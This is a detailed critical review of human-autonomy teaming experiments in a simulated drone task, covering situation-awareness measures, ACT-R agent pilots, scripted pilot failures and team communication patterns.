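When asked under SPAM whether the photo is done, the navigator might answer "yes" within two seconds, confidently but wrongly. Looking it up would not help, because the only relevant message the navigator can find is the pilot's false report. The photographer, busy typing an order to turn back, may postpone the question until the problem is over.

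SART may well rank the navigator's awareness above the photographer's when the reverse is true, because the navigator has had an easy few minutes and feels well informed, while the photographer has been struggling with a pilot that was not holding its position. If the team recovers the photo, both may rate themselves higher than they would have during the failure.

The CAST record depends on what the photographer does next. If the photographer orders the pilot back but forgets to tell the navigator, observers would log a perception, one message and an action, and could see that the navigator was left out. If the photographer says nothing, observers have little evidence and may not be able to tell whether the photographer noticed but kept quiet or never noticed at all.

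The overcome score is 1 if the team gets the photo in time, even if the navigator never learns that anything went wrong, and 0 otherwise, even if the photographer understood the situation correctly.

The measures therefore cover different parts of the six-step correction process.

| Measure | Hold an expectation | Notice the deviation | Attribute it to the agent | Choose a message | Persist | Check that it worked |
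|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Yes, through projection questions | Yes, if a freeze comes at the right time | Only if a question asks about the cause | No | No | Only if another freeze follows |
| SPAM | Yes | Yes, but the question may prompt it | Only if a question asks about the cause | No | No | Yes, but the question may prompt it |
| SART | No | Confidence only | No | No | No | Confidence only |
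| CAST | No | Only if the person speaks or acts | Sometimes, from the wording of a message | Yes | Yes, if observers log repeated messages | Partly, from later messages and actions |
| Overcome score | No | No | No | No | No | No, only the final result |
| Eye tracking | No | Shows where the person looked | No | No | No | Shows whether the person looked again |

Probes are most useful for the early steps and observation for the later ones. A study that used only one of them could easily lead to training in the wrong skill. For example, a better display of the distance will not help photographers who notice every early departure but give up after one message.

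### When the awareness score is also the outcome

The overcome score is the weakest of these measures as evidence about awareness, yet the drone studies use it to measure team situation awareness. Four teams can all score 0 for failing to get the photo but need quite different help. In the first, nobody notices that the pilot has left. In the second, the photographer notices a problem but blames the camera. In the third, the photographer sends one order to turn back and then gives up. The fourth team does everything right but runs out of time.

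A score of 1 is also ambiguous, because a photographer who happens to press the shutter while the drone is still just within range could get a good picture without realising that the pilot was leaving.

The *Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* paper contains a real case of this ambiguity. In the tenth mission, a low-performing team dealt with the automation failure but not with the autonomy failure or the cyberattack. The navigator took no part in the chat during the autonomy failure. During the attack, according to the paper, the photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or was unaware that anything was wrong. The paper then attributes the team's poor target processing efficiency to a lack of team situation awareness, even though neither its account nor the overcome score of 0 establishes whether the photographer was aware of the problem.

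The obvious criterion for overcoming an anticipation failure, getting a good photo, also creates a statistical problem. The same photo would determine both the team's awareness score and whether it loses 200 efficiency points, so some correlation between the two scores would be built in, whatever anybody on the team knew. Time spent at the target also affects efficiency, so the scores can differ, as they did for the team that scored 740. But the overlap is large enough that a correlation between them would be poor evidence that awareness improves performance. Moens and colleagues reject performance as a proxy for awareness for a related reason. Using it that way assumes a direct causal link and ignores everything else that can affect the result.

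The score can be defended using the theory of interactive team cognition. If team awareness is coordinated perception and action, the team has no hidden state of knowledge for the score to miss. On this view, SAGAT measures something real about individuals, but adding up their scores does not measure the team. Moens and colleagues have some sympathy with this view, arguing that performance in complex settings depends on how people coordinate and adapt, and that researchers need measures that treat the whole system as the unit of analysis.

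The defence is reasonable as a definition, although explaining a recovery by the overcome score would still be circular. The defence also supports CAST much better than it supports the overcome score. CAST records the parts of coordination, so a researcher could use it to test whether teams that told the navigator about the failure were quicker at the next target, a claim that could be false. The overcome score records only the result. Measures based on the timing of messages, such as determinism and recovery time, also describe coordination without depending on the photo.

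The drone researchers could separate some of these cases with data they already have. Every chat message has a time stamp, so they could record when someone first mentions the missing photo or orders the pilot back. A team that does so after 20 seconds and still fails has probably noticed the failure but been unable to fix it. The researchers would need a probe for the teams that say nothing. They could, for example, freeze the task during a failure to ask its questions in some teams and leave comparable teams uninterrupted, so that the questions could not affect every recovery.

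### What it would mean to probe the agent

None of these scores measures the AI pilot's own situation awareness. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, which covers 2,860 studies, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept that robots and software agents can have situation awareness. But Moens and colleagues note that such agents are hard to question or observe, and eye-tracking and heart-rate measures can't be used on them.

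Researchers could base questions for an AI pilot on the National Academies committee's account of what an AI teammate should represent. They might ask about the task, such as which target is current, what altitude applies there and whether the photo is done, and about teammates, such as what the photographer is waiting for. They might also ask how confident the pilot is that it understood the last message. They could score the answers just as they score a person's.

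A SAGAT freeze would not detect the scripted pilot's misunderstanding. The experimenter playing the pilot knows that the photo is missing and flies on because the script requires it, so the one team member that is supposed to be failing would score very well. The misunderstanding exists only in the pilot's behaviour, so these experiments can show how people respond to it but not how an agent that misunderstands sees the situation.

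With a real agent, in a program like the ACT-R pilot, researchers might be able to read the stored altitude for H-area directly and compare it with the one in the chat. The stored information could also show which fault led the pilot to report success in the example above. The program may have misread something and recorded the photo as taken. It may have recorded the photo as missing but sent a routine completion message anyway. Or it may keep no record of photos at all, and treat a target as finished once the drone has passed over it. The team sees the same false report in each case, but a developer would have to fix a different part of the program.

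Asking the agent is less reliable. An agent that can hold a conversation might give the right altitude when asked and still fly at the wrong one, because the process that produces its answers may not be the one that controls the aircraft. Researchers would have to compare its answers with what it does next. The question might also change the agent's behaviour, just as asking the navigator about the photo could prompt the navigator to check.

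Unlike a person, a software agent can be copied if researchers can save its complete state. They can then question the copy as often as they like while the original flies on undisturbed. They could also freeze the copy at the exact moment it leaves H-area, which random freezes of the human team would usually miss.

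## Experiments comparing teams with an AI pilot and teams with a human pilot

An agent can slow its team down without failing outright. If the pilot reaches the right altitude for H-area but doesn't tell anyone, for example, the photographer has to check the display or ask, and the team loses a few seconds there and at every later target. The first two drone experiments are relevant to this kind of weakness because the researchers had not yet begun to schedule pilot failures. In the first, they varied what people believed about the pilot, and in the second, they used a working program as the pilot.

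### Believing that the pilot is a machine

Twenty teams of three completed the first experiment, each flying five missions in one day. Each team's pilot was an ordinary participant who sat in another room and could write anything. The researchers told the navigator and photographer on ten teams that the pilot was a synthetic agent, and told those on the other ten that the pilot was a person at another site.

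Believing that the pilot was a machine made almost no difference to a team's mission score. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports averages of 256 out of 1,000 for teams who believed this and 259 for the rest. The score combines time spent in warning and alarm states, missed targets and the rate of good photos. The two groups also sent similar numbers of messages, and experimenters rated their coordination about equally.

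The navigators and photographers did seem to treat the supposed machine differently. They agreed more strongly that it was a good team member and that they would want the same pilot again. By the last mission, their teams reported a lower workload. They also made 696 suggestions over the experiment, compared with 511 in the other group, nearly all from the navigator or photographer. Cooke and colleagues think people felt a greater need to control a machine.

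The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The overall difference in suggestions was not statistically significant (p = 0.45), so a few talkative teams could have produced it. The groups differed only in how their suggestions varied across missions, and that difference met only a lenient standard. Teams that made more suggestions also did worse at their targets, but this may be because struggling teams had more reason to make suggestions.

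Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2018) draw a stronger conclusion from the same experiment in *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*. They report that teams who knew the pilot was human performed better and planned more, for example by asking where the drone would go after the next waypoint. On their account, merely believing the pilot was a machine made it harder to plan, and therefore to anticipate what teammates would need. The better performance was in target processing efficiency, according to *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*.

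The 2016 report found no significant difference in planning and left out the scores for individual targets. The planning result therefore seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data, which is a concern with only ten teams in each group.

It is also unclear how many people believed the story. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers with a "synthetic" pilot said they had at some point suspected the pilot was human. Cooke and colleagues suspect that the question itself gave some of them the idea. If the doubts were genuine, the experiment probably understates the effect of firmly believing that the pilot is synthetic. The comparison teams may also have differed in more than what they believed, because the *Evolution* paper says they met their pilot, and so saw the pilot's face, while signing consent forms.

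The experiment can't show whether belief affects team situation awareness, because Cooke and colleagues had problems collecting the data and did not report that measure. Four of the eight planned roadblocks were breaks in the chat channel, and these went largely unnoticed because people don't always answer chat messages at once.

### A working agent, a novice and an expert

For the second experiment, the US Air Force Research Laboratory built an AI pilot in ACT-R. The program had about 2,400 production rules, each specifying what to do when certain conditions hold, and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Separate components read messages, wrote messages and flew the aircraft. A fourth component kept a model of the situation, which the other three used and updated.

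The agent had trouble understanding English. After trial runs with project staff as teammates, the researchers gave participants message templates instead of spending longer on the program's language, because they mainly wanted to study teamwork. Even so, the agent stopped interacting with its teammates in four of the 50 missions, although they were sending well-structured messages on time, so "working as designed" slightly overstates how well it performed. The researchers estimated the scores for those missions statistically.

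Thirty teams took part. Ten had the agent as pilot, ten had a novice, who was a third participant, and ten had an expert played by an experimenter. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2016), in *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams*, explain that the expert asked teammates questions so that they passed information at the right time. For instance, as the drone approached a target, the expert might ask which altitude the camera needed before the photographer mentioned it.

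The averages below come from Cooke and colleagues.

| Measure | Agent pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing efficiency (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Experimenters' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
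| Repeated requests per mission | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Questions about teammates' status, first and last missions | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

Agent teams did about as well as novice teams over a whole mission but handled individual targets less efficiently, as McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) also report in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. The agent teams' 44-point lead in mission score was not statistically significant, but their 46-point deficit in efficiency was. That deficit is large enough to matter, since it equals 46 extra seconds inside the radius of every target, or an extra bad or missing photo at nearly one target in four.

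The pilot's individual score deducts points for alarms, warnings, visiting waypoints in the wrong order and straying off course. In 120 earlier test runs with simple software teammates, the agent averaged 889, better than the novices scored. With human teammates it averaged 608, and its scores varied about three times as much as the novices'. The test runs were not a controlled comparison, but they suggest the agent could fly well enough when it received messages in a form it could handle.

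Expert teams were also the best at overcoming roadblocks, which in this experiment were mainly new targets that appeared during a mission. Their odds of success, meaning the chance of overcoming a roadblock divided by the chance of not overcoming it, were about 4.2 times those of novice teams and about seven times those of agent teams. For example, if novice teams had overcome half of their roadblocks, expert teams would have overcome about 81% and agent teams about 38%.

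The gap between agent and novice teams was not significant, but with ten teams per group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2019), in *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, used a finer measure, CAST, to record how teams shared information about the new targets. They found that agent teams coordinated significantly less than all-human teams, but the all-human group included the expert teams, who may account for part of that gap.

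### Sending information before anyone asks

Researchers say that team members "push" information when they send it without being asked and "pull" it when they ask for it. For example, a photographer pushes by writing "Got the photo", while a pilot pulls by asking whether the photo is done. Pushing saves a step, but the sender has to know what the other person will need and when.

A chat log in Nancy Cooke's 2019 talk *Can Autonomy be a Good Team Player?* shows how the ACT-R pilot communicates with its teammates. The photographer reports a good photo and tells the pilot to go on, then 42 seconds later tells it to go to the next waypoint. The pilot answers neither message. Later the navigator announces a target called S-STE and its altitude limits. The pilot asks what comes after S-STE before the navigator has sent the target's speed limits, which arrive 81 seconds after the question. The pilot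 can ask for information it lacks, but it does not tell the photographer what it is doing or wait for the navigator to finish a set of instructions.

Cooke and colleagues describe agent teams as pulling information more than they pushed it. The counts in the table support the narrower claim that these teams volunteered fewer status updates and repeated more requests. But they asked fewer questions about one another's status than the other teams. That count may leave out routine requests such as "what is the next waypoint?", so the comparison for total pulling could be different. The *Evolution* paper also reports that all-human teams pushed and pulled more.

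In the novice teams, questions about status fell by about half over the five missions, as would happen if people learned to supply information before anyone asked. The agent teams showed no such fall. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign of immature coordination, but the number of questions had little room to fall, because the agent teams started at 5.5 per mission, below the 7.4 at which the novice teams finished.

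The *Evolution* paper also reports that pushing correlated with better team situation awareness and performance. Expert teams pushed the most and also had the most skilful pilot, so the pilot's skill may explain some of the correlation. Pushing helped performance less in the agent teams, according to the paper. That is plausible, because information helps only if the recipient can use it. For example, a photographer's warning that the camera needs another 20 seconds doesn't help if the agent has no rule for waiting.

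### Did the agent's habits spread?

*Evolution* makes its most ambitious claim about entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating gradually changes how the others communicate. The agent rarely volunteered information, and according to the paper, the navigator and photographer began to do the same, answering questions but otherwise keeping information to themselves. The expert had the opposite effect, because well-timed questions showed teammates what the pilot would want next. The timing of messages seems to fit this account, since communication in the agent teams was more rigid.

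Riedl, Savage and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about AI teammates, describing AI as a "social forcefield" that influences how people speak, what they attend to and how they relate to one another.

The message counts are weaker evidence for entrainment than they appear, because they include the pilot's own messages. According to Cooke's talk, the agent sent fewer status updates than the human pilots did. If the three members of a novice team contributed equally to the team's 19 updates per mission, the pilot sent about six, which is more than the 4.4-update gap between novice and agent teams. The agent's lower output could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the navigator and photographer sent as many updates as they would with a human pilot.

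Entrainment should also take time, but agent teams asked about as few questions in the first mission as in the last. People may have become quieter during the practice mission, before the counting began.

A simpler explanation for any change in the human teammates may be that they were adapting sensibly to a program that understood English poorly. The researchers had told them to avoid cryptic or ambiguous messages, which could make the agent malfunction. A careful photographer would therefore send only what the template required.

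A later experiment fits this explanation. Bhatti and colleagues found that when things went wrong, people pushed more information to each other but less to the AI pilot. People would probably do this if they had learned that the AI pilot was hard to talk to, whereas a general habit of silence should have made them quieter with each other too. However, the AI pilot also had failures built into its script, which gave people another reason to stop talking to it.

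The results from the expert condition partly conflict with this. Demir and colleagues (2019) say that the expert followed a script and used a limited range of messages, like the agent, yet expert teams shared the most status information. A limited range of messages is therefore not enough on its own to make a team share little information. But the expert was a person, and could presumably understand a misspelled or oddly worded message even if the script restricted the reply. The experiment separates the effect of what a pilot can write from the effect of when it asks questions, but it doesn't separate either effect from that of what the pilot can understand.

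The pilots in the belief experiment were ordinary English speakers, so there was no language problem. The planning result is in doubt, but if people did plan less with a pilot they believed was a machine, then expectations can make a team more passive even when the pilot understands everything. That would count against language as the whole explanation. Entrainment would not explain the result either, because there was no quiet agent to imitate.

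On balance, the experiments show that the type of pilot changes how much a team communicates, but not that people absorbed the agent's habits. Researchers could test for such a habit by replacing the agent with a human pilot after several missions. If the navigator and photographer stayed quiet with the new pilot, they would have acquired the habit. If they began volunteering information at once, they had probably been adapting to the agent.

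### What a more fluent agent would change

Both experiments used briefly trained students, and 60 of the 70 in the second were men. Both also used the same task under largely routine conditions, so the results may not apply to crews who have worked together for months, or to jobs where a late message has worse consequences than a missed photo.

The most dated part of the evidence is the agent's poor English, which a 2026 language model would not share. The message templates were a response to this weakness, and so probably were some of the repeated requests. If people said less because writing to the agent was risky, a fluent agent should remove that reason. The four missions in which the agent stopped responding also reflect the state of one program, so they are weak evidence about AI teammates in general.

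Knowing what a teammate needs is a separate ability from understanding language. An agent could understand every message and still leave the photographer to read the altitude off the display, or ask for the next waypoint while the navigator was still describing the current one. Better language comprehension would let the agent understand a complaint about this, but the teammate would first have to notice the problem and complain.

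The expert teams' success is the best evidence that timely sharing matters. Their advantage was not only due to the ACT-R program's poor English, because they also beat novice teams whose pilots were fluent. But the expert was also the better pilot, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from timing. Cooke and colleagues could test this by having the same expert fly some missions while speaking only in reply to questions.

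## Experiments that made the agent fail on purpose

In the third experiment, an experimenter following a script replaced the ACT-R pilot, so every team faced the same failures at the same targets in the same order.

### Nineteen failures in ten missions

The participants were 21 men and 23 women aged 18 to 36, who worked in pairs as navigator and photographer. Each pair flew four missions in the first session and six in the second. Lematta reports that participants saw their individual and team scores next to the high scores after each mission. The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine contained one automation failure and one autonomy failure, and the tenth also ended with a simulated hijacking of the pilot.

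Most accounts report 22 teams, but *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* reports 20. The difference may be two teams that the researchers excluded when they sorted teams by performance. According to Lematta, one had measurement errors and the other performed extremely badly. Lematta also excluded a team whose messages from one mission were missing, leaving 19 to analyse.

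Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), describe the failures in most detail and give the time limit for each.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What teammates see | What corrects it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: full comprehension | The pilot cannot take in a message | The pilot asks again for information they have sent | Resend the waypoint information | 7 min |
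| Autonomy: anticipation | The pilot leaves before the photographer has a picture | The drone turns towards the next waypoint | The navigator or photographer directs the pilot back to the missed target | 7 min |
| Autonomy: partial comprehension | The pilot misapplies a message | The altitude or airspeed is wrong for the target | The photographer repeats the correct setting until the pilot adopts it, or the navigator sends the next target's details | 7 min |
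| Automation: photographer's display | The photographer loses waypoint, time, distance and course readings | The photographer's own screen is missing them | The photographer gets the readings from the pilot or another teammate | 5 min |
| Automation: pilot's altitude and airspeed | The pilot cannot see or change these settings | The pilot needs figures it normally has | The photographer reads them off another screen | 7 min |
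| Automation: pilot's wider display | The pilot also loses time, distance and bearing | The pilot needs several figures at once | The photographer and navigator supply them between them | 7 min |

In an automation failure, the missing information is still on a teammate's screen, and the team has to work out whose. When the photographer's display fails, the natural teammate to ask is the pilot, which is also the one most likely to misunderstand the question. In a comprehension failure, someone has usually already sent the right information, and the difficulty is getting the pilot to act on it.

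Cooke's 2019 talk sets out the order in which teams met the failures.

| Mission | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Photographer's display, 2nd target | Full comprehension, 4th target |
| 3 | Pilot's altitude and airspeed, 4th target | Anticipation, 2nd target |
| 4 | Pilot's wider display, 1st target | Partial comprehension, 3rd target |
| 5 | Pilot's wider display, 2nd target | Anticipation, 4th target |
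| 6 | Photographer's display, 4th target | Full comprehension, 2nd target |
| 7 | Pilot's altitude and airspeed, 1st target | Anticipation, 3rd target |
| 8 | Pilot's wider display, 3rd target | Partial comprehension, 1st target |
| 9 | Pilot's altitude and airspeed, 3rd target | Anticipation, 5th target |
| 10 | Pilot's wider display, 2nd target | Partial comprehension, 4th target, then the hijacking |

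Accounts of the ninth mission differ. Lematta says the photographer's display failed, not the pilot's, and Grimm and colleagues list a partial comprehension failure at the first target instead of an early departure. The hijacking took up the last 10 minutes of the tenth mission according to Cooke and to Grimm and colleagues, but the last 20 according to Lematta.

### How often teams recovered

Teams overcame 65% of the automation failures, 64% of the autonomy failures and 41% of the hijackings, according to Cooke's talk. If all 22 teams faced all nine failures of each kind, the first two figures differ by only about two episodes in 198. The talk does not break down the 64% by the three kinds of autonomy failure, and the *Evolution* paper gives the direction of the results but no percentages. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether teams found it harder to bring the pilot back to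 a target or to correct its altitude.

The two kinds of failure may not have been equally hard, even though the success rates were nearly equal, because the researchers chose how severe each failure would be and how long a team had to deal with it. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (2019), Demir, McNeese and colleagues set the time limit for each failure according to its difficulty, which would tend to even out the success rates.

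The same paper did find a difference in how promptly teams worked out and carried out a response, with teams more resilient in automation failures than in autonomy failures. Demir and colleagues suggest that automation failures were more explicit, because at least one team member was talking to the others about the problem, while the pilot's odd behaviour took longer to identify. They also suggest that people may have trusted the pilot too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue. The two sets of results are compatible if teams usually understood the situation eventually but took longer when the pilot was at fault.

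Over the missions, teams overcame more automation failures but fewer autonomy failures, so practice seems to have helped only with the first kind. Their mission scores, efficiency at targets and teamwork ratings from the experimenters all rose over the same period, so they were not simply getting tired or careless.

The decline is hard to interpret because the order of the autonomy failures was not balanced. The researchers consider partial comprehension failures the most complex of the three types and full comprehension failures the least complex. Teams faced full comprehension failures only in missions 2 and 6, and partial ones in missions 4, 8 and 10.

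A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose teams never get better or worse, and always overcome 80% of full comprehension failures, 65% of anticipation failures and 50% of partial comprehension failures. Their overall success rate would be 63%, close to the real one. A straight line fitted to their success rates across the nine missions would still fall by two percentage points per mission, or 16 points from the second mission to the tenth. If Grimm and colleagues are right about mission 9, the line would fall even faster. The tenth mission was also the one with 20 targets, which left teams less time to recover from a failure.

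The improvement with automation failures is more convincing. Their order was also unfavourable, since the most severe display failure occurred in missions 4, 5, 8 and 10. If the three display failures had the same invented success rates, from mildest to most severe, the result would again be a decline. The teams improved anyway, which suggests they had learned something.

Growing overtrust is a less likely reason for the decline in overcoming autonomy failures, because participants' trust in the pilot fell over time. Teams saw their scores after every mission, so they may also have learned to give up on difficult targets to save time for others. A team that did this would fail to overcome the autonomy failure but do better on the mission overall. The chat logs could show how often this happened, since the navigator or photographer would probably have told the pilot to move on.

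### Repeating the same order

An automation failure requires a message that the team does not normally send. For example, the photographer has no reason to tell the pilot the aircraft's altitude until the pilot's display fails. Once the photographer has done this, the same solution works the next time, so success should rise with practice.

When the pilot misunderstands, someone has to correct it by resending an ordinary message, perhaps several times. Lematta describes the solution to comprehension failures as persistently sharing the waypoint information. Having solved one before helps less here, because the hard part is to keep sending the information while the pilot gives no sign of having understood.

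Suppose the pilot is flying at 2,000 feet and the photographer needs more than 3,000. The photographer takes a minute to notice, repeats the request, and then waits 90 seconds after each message to see whether the drone climbs. That allows four attempts before the seven minutes are up, though the last leaves little time for the picture. A photographer who waits three minutes between messages gets only two useful attempts. Both photographers have noticed the error and know how to correct it, but the first is much more likely to succeed.

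Cooke's talk makes a similar distinction, linking recovery from automation failures to adaptivity (how well a team changes the way its members interact) and recovery from autonomy failures to consistency and persistence. It adds that persistence may be connected with individual traits and attitudes, including trust. This is plausible, since one determined photographer can correct the pilot without the navigator's help, whereas recovering from the most severe display failure requires both of them.

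Persistence works in this experiment partly because the pilot is scripted to apply the right altitude eventually if the photographer keeps repeating it. A real program that misread a sentence because of its wording might misread it the same way every time, in which case the photographer would do better to rephrase it. The experiment therefore gives people good reason to keep trying after the first message, but much less reason to send the same message again.

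Repeatedly correcting a teammate while operating a camera or planning a route also takes effort. High-performing teams reported as much workload as low-performing teams, and more than the teams in between. Navigators reported a higher workload than photographers. These ratings cover whole missions, so they don't show how much of the workload came from dealing with the pilot.

### The hijacking

The hijacked pilot flies towards enemy territory and reports nothing wrong. The navigator or photographer has to contact "Intelligence", played by another experimenter over the chat. Grimm and colleagues, who also used the attack in a later experiment, specify that someone must explicitly report that the drone is off its route and heading for an enemy area.

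None of the nine earlier autonomy failures had a remedy like this, because the team could solve each one by sending the pilot the right message. A photographer who had learned to persist might well have kept ordering the hijacked pilot to turn round, and would have failed despite noticing the problem and blaming the right teammate.

The 41% success rate corresponds to nine of the 22 teams. Like any overcome score, it does not show whether the other 13 missed the change of course or noticed it but didn't think to tell Intelligence. Each team also faced the attack only once, so the result does not show whether teams would have learned to handle it.

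### What teams wrote during a failure

The researchers also sorted the chat messages into pushes and pulls. Status updates, suggestions and plans counted as pushes, while questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests counted as pulls. Two experimenters coded the messages independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for pushes and 0.86 for pulls (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then divided each count by the minutes the team had spent dealing with the situation.

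The researchers expected better teams to volunteer more information (push) and request less (pull) as failures grew harder. In earlier studies of all-human teams, members who anticipated their teammates' needs had spent less time on questions during busy periods. In this experiment, the rates of both pushing and pulling rose.

| Messages per minute | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
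|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, all teams | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| Pushes, high-performing teams | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushes, medium-performing teams | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Pushes, low-performing teams | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulls, all teams | 0.78 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| Pulls, high-performing teams | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulls, medium-performing teams | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pulls, low-performing teams | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

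It makes sense that questions did not disappear, because a question can help a team find out what has gone wrong. If the drone is too low, asking the pilot for its target altitude would show whether it has misread the request or is still climbing. People can ask fewer questions in routine work because they know roughly what each teammate needs, but during a failure they may not know this.

However, some of the extra pulls come from the script, because the counts include the pilot's own messages, such as the questions it repeats during full comprehension failures. Those questions cannot be the whole explanation, because pulls during autonomy failures were most frequent in mission 5, at 1.73 per minute, and the failure in that mission was an early departure rather than a full comprehension failure.

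Pushes were least frequent during full comprehension failures, more frequent during anticipation failures, and most frequent during partial comprehension failures, probably because people had to keep sending the pilot the correct setting. In missions 4 and 8, which combined the most severe failure of each kind, pushes peaked and pulls dropped, as the researchers had predicted. Mission 10 combined the same two failures, but its rate of pulls was significantly higher than mission 8's. There is therefore only weak evidence that severe failures make teams switch from asking for information to sending it.

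#### Did pushing help teams recover?

The high-performing teams reacted more strongly when the pilot was at fault. Their pushes rose from 1.59 per minute in automation failures to 2.04 in autonomy failures, while the low-performing teams' pushes barely changed. Over seven minutes of an autonomy failure, that would be about 14 pushes for a high-performing team and 10 or 11 for a low-performing one. Teams within each group varied considerably, with standard deviations of about one push per minute. The detailed comparisons for pushes were also between kinds of failure within each group, so they support the claim that the groups reacted differently more directly than they support a gap of any particular size.

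The way the researchers grouped the teams makes it harder to conclude that a team should send more information when an agent misunderstands. A clustering program sorted the teams by their mission scores, their efficiency at targets and the number of failures they overcame, so high-performing teams were better at overcoming failures partly by definition. Teams could also overcome the failures only by communicating, and the researchers acknowledge that the manipulation and the analysis may share some variance. To some extent, the finding is that teams that solved more problems by sending messages sent more of the relevant kind of message.

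Using rates creates another difficulty. If the researchers stopped the clock when a team recovered, a fast recovery would raise the rate of pushes even if the pushes had done nothing to speed it up. For example, a photographer who sends four pushes and has the picture after two minutes has a rate of 2.0 per minute, while one who sends seven pushes over seven minutes and never gets the picture has a rate of 1.0, despite sending more.

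The researchers checked whether the better teams were just more talkative. The total number of chat messages did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.80), and they conclude that their findings are specific to pushing and pulling. The check rules out a simple difference in how much people typed, but it used total messages, while the main analysis used messages per minute. Teams that sent the same number of messages but recovered at different speeds could still produce the pattern in the table.

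Changes over time don't resolve the question either. Pushing increased from mission 2 to mission 4, dipped in mission 5, when teams returned from a break of a week or more, and then rose again through mission 10. If pushing were the main thing teams needed, they should have become better at handling autonomy failures, but they became worse. The later failures may have been harder and required more pushes, so the order of the failures could explain both trends.

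The rates also don't show who received the messages. If people pushed more information to each other but less to the pilot, as Bhatti and colleagues found in a later experiment, some of the increase may have been the navigator and photographer discussing the pilot. That could help them agree on what was wrong, but the drone would stay where it was until one of them told the pilot.

A fairer test would count only messages sent to the pilot in the first minute or two of each failure, before most teams had recovered. If teams that sent more corrections in that period went on to recover more often, that would be much better evidence that the corrections helped.

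### New messages and repeated ones

Lematta searched the same chat logs for signs that teams were trying new ways of communicating. A message counted as novel if its content, sender or recipient made it unique in the team's history. For instance, the navigator might start also sending the photographer waypoint details that normally went only to the pilot. Lematta excluded routine messages about targets because their new place names and altitudes would have outnumbered the other novel messages.

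High-performing teams sent an average of 45.6 novel messages per mission, middle-performing teams 22.5 and low-performing teams 36.5. Only the difference between the high and middle groups was significant. Lematta set a lenient threshold for significance, p < 0.10, because there were only five teams in the high group and seven in each of the others.

The weakest teams experimented a good deal, so experimenting is evidently not enough. Lematta suggests that they may have done it at the wrong time, for example by sending information about other waypoints while the team was trying to photograph a target, and that better teams may have waited until they had the picture. This is a guess, because the counts don't record timing.

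The middle group is the most useful for understanding how people correct the agent, because its teams could apparently deal with a fair number of failures without sending many novel messages. They overcame an average of 1.43 failures per mission, compared with 1.80 for the high group and 1.15 for the low group. The difference between the middle and high groups was not significant, even though the middle teams sent only half as many novel messages. However, the middle teams' overall mission score was well below the high group's.

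This fits the idea that autonomy failures require persistence. A photographer who types "Go back to H-area" three times adds at most one novel message to the count but may still get the photo. Lematta's measure is better suited to display failures, where the team has to find a new way to pass on information. The published averages cover whole missions, so they do not show whether novel messages were more common during display failures.

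Teams sent 36 to 43 novel messages per mission in the first four missions, 26 to 32 in the next five, and 45 in the tenth. They had encountered every kind of display and pilot failure by the end of mission 4, and the hijacking was new in mission 10. Lematta concludes that unfamiliar problems prompt teams to try new ways of interacting.

The early missions only weakly support that conclusion. Teams sent 43 novel messages in mission 1, which had no failures, because almost anything a new team writes is new to it. Mission 10 is better evidence, because after nine missions of messages teams should have found it hardest to write something new. But mission 10 also had far more targets than the other missions, and Lematta's exclusion of routine messages would not remove the extra problems and discussions that come with a busier mission.

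## Message logs and system records: measuring how a team reorganises

Lematta had to read the chat to decide which messages were new. Researchers can also look for changes in how a team works without reading the messages, by using their timing and a second-by-second record of the aircraft and its controls. The simulation already saves this information, so nobody has to interrupt the task to collect it. But the records contain only what people did, so researchers have to infer what they had noticed.

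### Determinism: how often a pattern of messages repeats

For each minute of a mission, the drone researchers write 1 for each team member who sent a message and 0 for each who didn't. They then look for matches between each minute and every later minute. Determinism is the percentage of matches that belong to a longer repeated pattern.

Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the comparison with the series 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Suppose it describes eleven minutes of the photographer's messages. Of the 55 possible pairs of minutes, 27 match, because the photographer either wrote in both minutes or was silent in both. Some matches form runs. For example, minutes 4 to 7 consist of a minute with a message and three silent minutes, and minutes 8 to 11 repeat that pattern, which makes a run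 of four. The series has nine isolated matches, seven runs of two and one run of four.

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* gives the formula, which amounts to:

DET = [Σ l × P(l), for l = m to N] ÷ [Σ l × P(l), for l = 1 to N]

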